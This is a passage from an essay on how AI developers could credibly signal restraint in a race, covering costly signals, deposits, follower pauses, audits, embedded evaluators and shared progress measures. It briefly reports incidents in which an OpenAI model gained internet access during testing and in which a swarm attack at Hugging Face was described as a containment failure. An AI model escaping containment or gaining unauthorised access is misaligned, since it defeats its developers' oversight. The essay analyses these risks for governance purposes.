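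A rival that reads this policy learns that proof of its own restraint should be enough to make Anthropic more careful. This is useful in the assurance zone, but it doesn't determine which firm shows restraint first. Two cautious firms with identical policies could each keep racing while waiting for strong evidence of the other's restraint.

The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to privately use its rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors pose similar risks anyway, it has to publish an analysis of those competitors and of what it did to encourage regulation. If Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, its board and an independent trust must also approve the decision.

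Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* explains. OpenAI's safeguards therefore stay in place until a rival makes such a release, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay don't begin until it has evidence about its rivals. Suspicion alone wouldn't trigger OpenAI's clause. But a cautious rival can see from the clause that one careless release by any developer could loosen OpenAI's safeguards too, which gives that rival another reason to worry about the least careful developer.

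OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that relies on such a clause takes the risk that the firm that wrote it will change it.

### Restraint that costs something

A firm can be more convincing by giving something up than by making a statement. In the earlier example, if half of cautious firms would delay a model but only a tenth of reckless ones would, a delay by B would lower A's estimate of the chance that B is reckless from 30 percent to 8 percent, which is low enough for A to wait.

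Both leading developers have recently delayed model development. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access on September 20. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that at the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security and monitoring.

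Anthropic's delay is the better evidence of caution in one respect, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, whereas even a reckless firm might stop for 11 days to repair a leak. However, Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent after the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would cost the company much. AI stocks had fallen in September, when the whole industry seemed likely to slow down.

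*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why even a large sacrifice may fail to reassure a rival. It distinguishes four kinds of costly signal that a state could send:

- Sunk costs, which the state pays at once whatever it does later.
- Instalment costs, which it will have to keep paying whatever it does.
- Tied hands, which cost it something only if it breaks its word, such as a public promise.
- Reducible costs, which it pays at the start and recovers if it keeps its word.

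Sunk and instalment costs are a flawed way to earn trust, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted and so will incur them too. The same is true in the running example. Suppose a cautious firm values winning at 1, a reckless firm values it at 2, and the danger level is 0.35. If both firms would otherwise deploy, persuading the rival to wait is worth 1.16 to the cautious firm, which can then wait too, and 1.54 to the reckless firm, which can then deploy unopposed. The reckless firm would therefore spend any sum that the cautious firm would spend to gain its rival's trust.

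A deposit that the firm loses only if it deploys works much better, because a firm that keeps its word pays nothing. A deposit of more than 0.6 would make waiting the dominant choice even for the reckless firm. A rival that could see the deposit wouldn't need to know which kind of firm it faced, and iterated dominance could begin. For a firm already known to be cautious, a deposit of 0.2 would be enough.

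*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its promise. But a loss that looks enormous today might be trivial to a state that AI had made far richer, or the state might be strong enough to take the chips back. Its leaders' goals could also change once they had more power. A public promise has a similar weakness, because a state that no longer needs others may not care about its reputation.

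Courts can still enforce contracts against AI companies, so a deposit would be easier to arrange for them than for a superpower. So far the developers' sacrifices have mostly been sunk costs, such as lost training time, or promises that put their reputations at stake.

### Should the follower pause first?

People usually ask the leader of a race to slow down, since it has a lead to spare. There is also a case for the follower to pause first. Suppose the follower can't catch up at current speeds, gains nothing extra by coming second, and would rather lose to the leader than die in a disaster. Then it gives up nothing by pausing. If the leader can see the pause, it no longer has to hurry and can use some of its lead to work on safety.

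The follower doesn't need to trust the leader for a pause to make sense. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent if the leader hurries and 20 percent if it slows down. If there is an even chance that the leader will slow down in response to the follower's pause, the pause cuts the chance of disaster to 25 percent. If the leader doesn't slow down, the follower is no worse off, because it was going to lose the race anyway.

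The leader doesn't need to trust the follower's motives either. It only needs to know that it would see the follower restart and that the follower couldn't then overtake it, for example by discovering a new method. The first promise in Anthropic's policy would already require Anthropic to delay if it were ahead and its competitors' pause gave it clear evidence that none of them would soon have a comparable model. The delay would last until Anthropic could show that the risk was contained.

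But the argument is fragile because a follower rarely knows that it has lost. Suppose the follower values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by the leader at 0.5, and a disaster at 0. With the probabilities above, pausing is better only if the follower's chance of winning is below about 7 percent. This is why the trailing state keeps racing in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion case.

Coming second can also be worth a lot, because a company with the second-best model still has customers. A company may think it needs to lead for other reasons. TheZvi reports that Anthropic said in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place". If several firms are behind, the leader may not be able to relax until all of them have paused. The firms far behind the two leaders have the most reason to consider pausing, but Meta, at least, doesn't seem to think the danger calls for it.

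### Could a firm see a rival stop?

Everyone can see whether a company has released a model, but outsiders can't see it being trained. An 11-day pause could end before a rival was confident that it had begun. As in the models of late detection and hidden progress, a firm will find it easier to hold back if it learns quickly what its rivals are doing internally.

In September 2026 developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The outside audits agreed with the White House have barely started. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An audit of those controls might find that a company follows its own rules without showing whether it has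 slowed down, and rivals won't learn anything from findings that stay private.

Evaluation findings could stay private. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced models. A company might know its own results under such a framework without knowing what its rivals had to demonstrate. This resembles the regulator that briefs each firm separately, which creates mutual knowledge at best.

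Evaluators embedded in a company would see more than auditors who visit occasionally. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving an outside team such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that the team can check training as well as finished models and report incidents. He compares this to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. If the teams at both companies published what they found, each could learn fairly soon that the other had slowed down.

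Companies also report on models they haven't released. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, assesses a model identified only as "Model 2". A month's delay is short compared with the lags that Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms could often tolerate. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic decides that a model poses these greater risks, so silence could mean either that there is no such model or that Anthropic hasn't decided yet.

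Disclosure can be faster. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's unreleased Astra model might pose a critical danger, one day after the company concluded that it couldn't rule this out. Such a warning can make the danger common knowledge, but it also reveals to rivals how far ahead the company is. In the assurance zone, learning this could frighten a rival that doubts the company's intentions.

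OpenAI has since begun publishing its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to use such measures to set shared limits, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. If every developer published comparable figures, they would all see a slowdown at the same time. But a company could leave out its best model, so an independent party would have to check the figures.

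| Measure | Doubt about intent | Time to detect a stop | Common knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public statements and policies | Reduces it slightly | No effect | Of the words, but not of the beliefs behind them |
| Delaying a model | Reduces it if a reckless firm would not do the same | No effect unless outsiders can confirm the delay | Of the delay, if it is public and confirmed |
| A deposit lost on deployment | Reduces it a lot if the deposit is large enough | No effect | Of the firm's incentives, if the terms are public |
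| Private audits | Little effect on rivals | Little effect on rivals | None |
| Embedded evaluators who publish | Reduces it somewhat | Shortens it | Of what they find, if rivals trust them |
| Shared progress measures | Little effect | Shortens it | Of each firm's speed, if someone checks the figures |

### The case that none of this can work

One objection is that no one can verify that something doesn't exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a worried state would need to confirm that the AI systems it knows about are harmless to it and that there are no others. Evaluators can help with the first task, but ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Developers would also have to reveal a lot about their systems without teaching rivals how to copy them.

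This is a strong objection to an agreement between the United States and China, where Amodei himself considers verification a serious challenge. It is weaker for an agreement between American companies, which can already let the same evaluators in. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. If so, American companies could slow down for as long as that lead lasted without first having to trust China.

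Martin describes a more fatalistic view within the industry, that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. If that is true, no halt can be permanent, but a delay could still be valuable if researchers used the time to make the technology safer, as supporters of pacing hope.

The other objection is that developers can't have common knowledge of a danger they don't agree exists. On David Lewis's account, a public event creates common knowledge only if it indicates the same thing to everyone. The Hugging Face attack seemed public enough, but people interpreted it differently. Amodei took it to show that a more capable swarm with similar aims could cause a catastrophe. AI Central reports that the security researcher Dan Guido called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", because OpenAI had deliberately disabled safety systems for the test. On that view, better engineering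 might be enough to deal with the danger.

More evidence could narrow this disagreement, particularly if evaluators ran the same tests at every company and published the results together. But developers who agreed on every test result could still have different first thresholds, because evidence can't determine how much danger is worth accepting for the prize.
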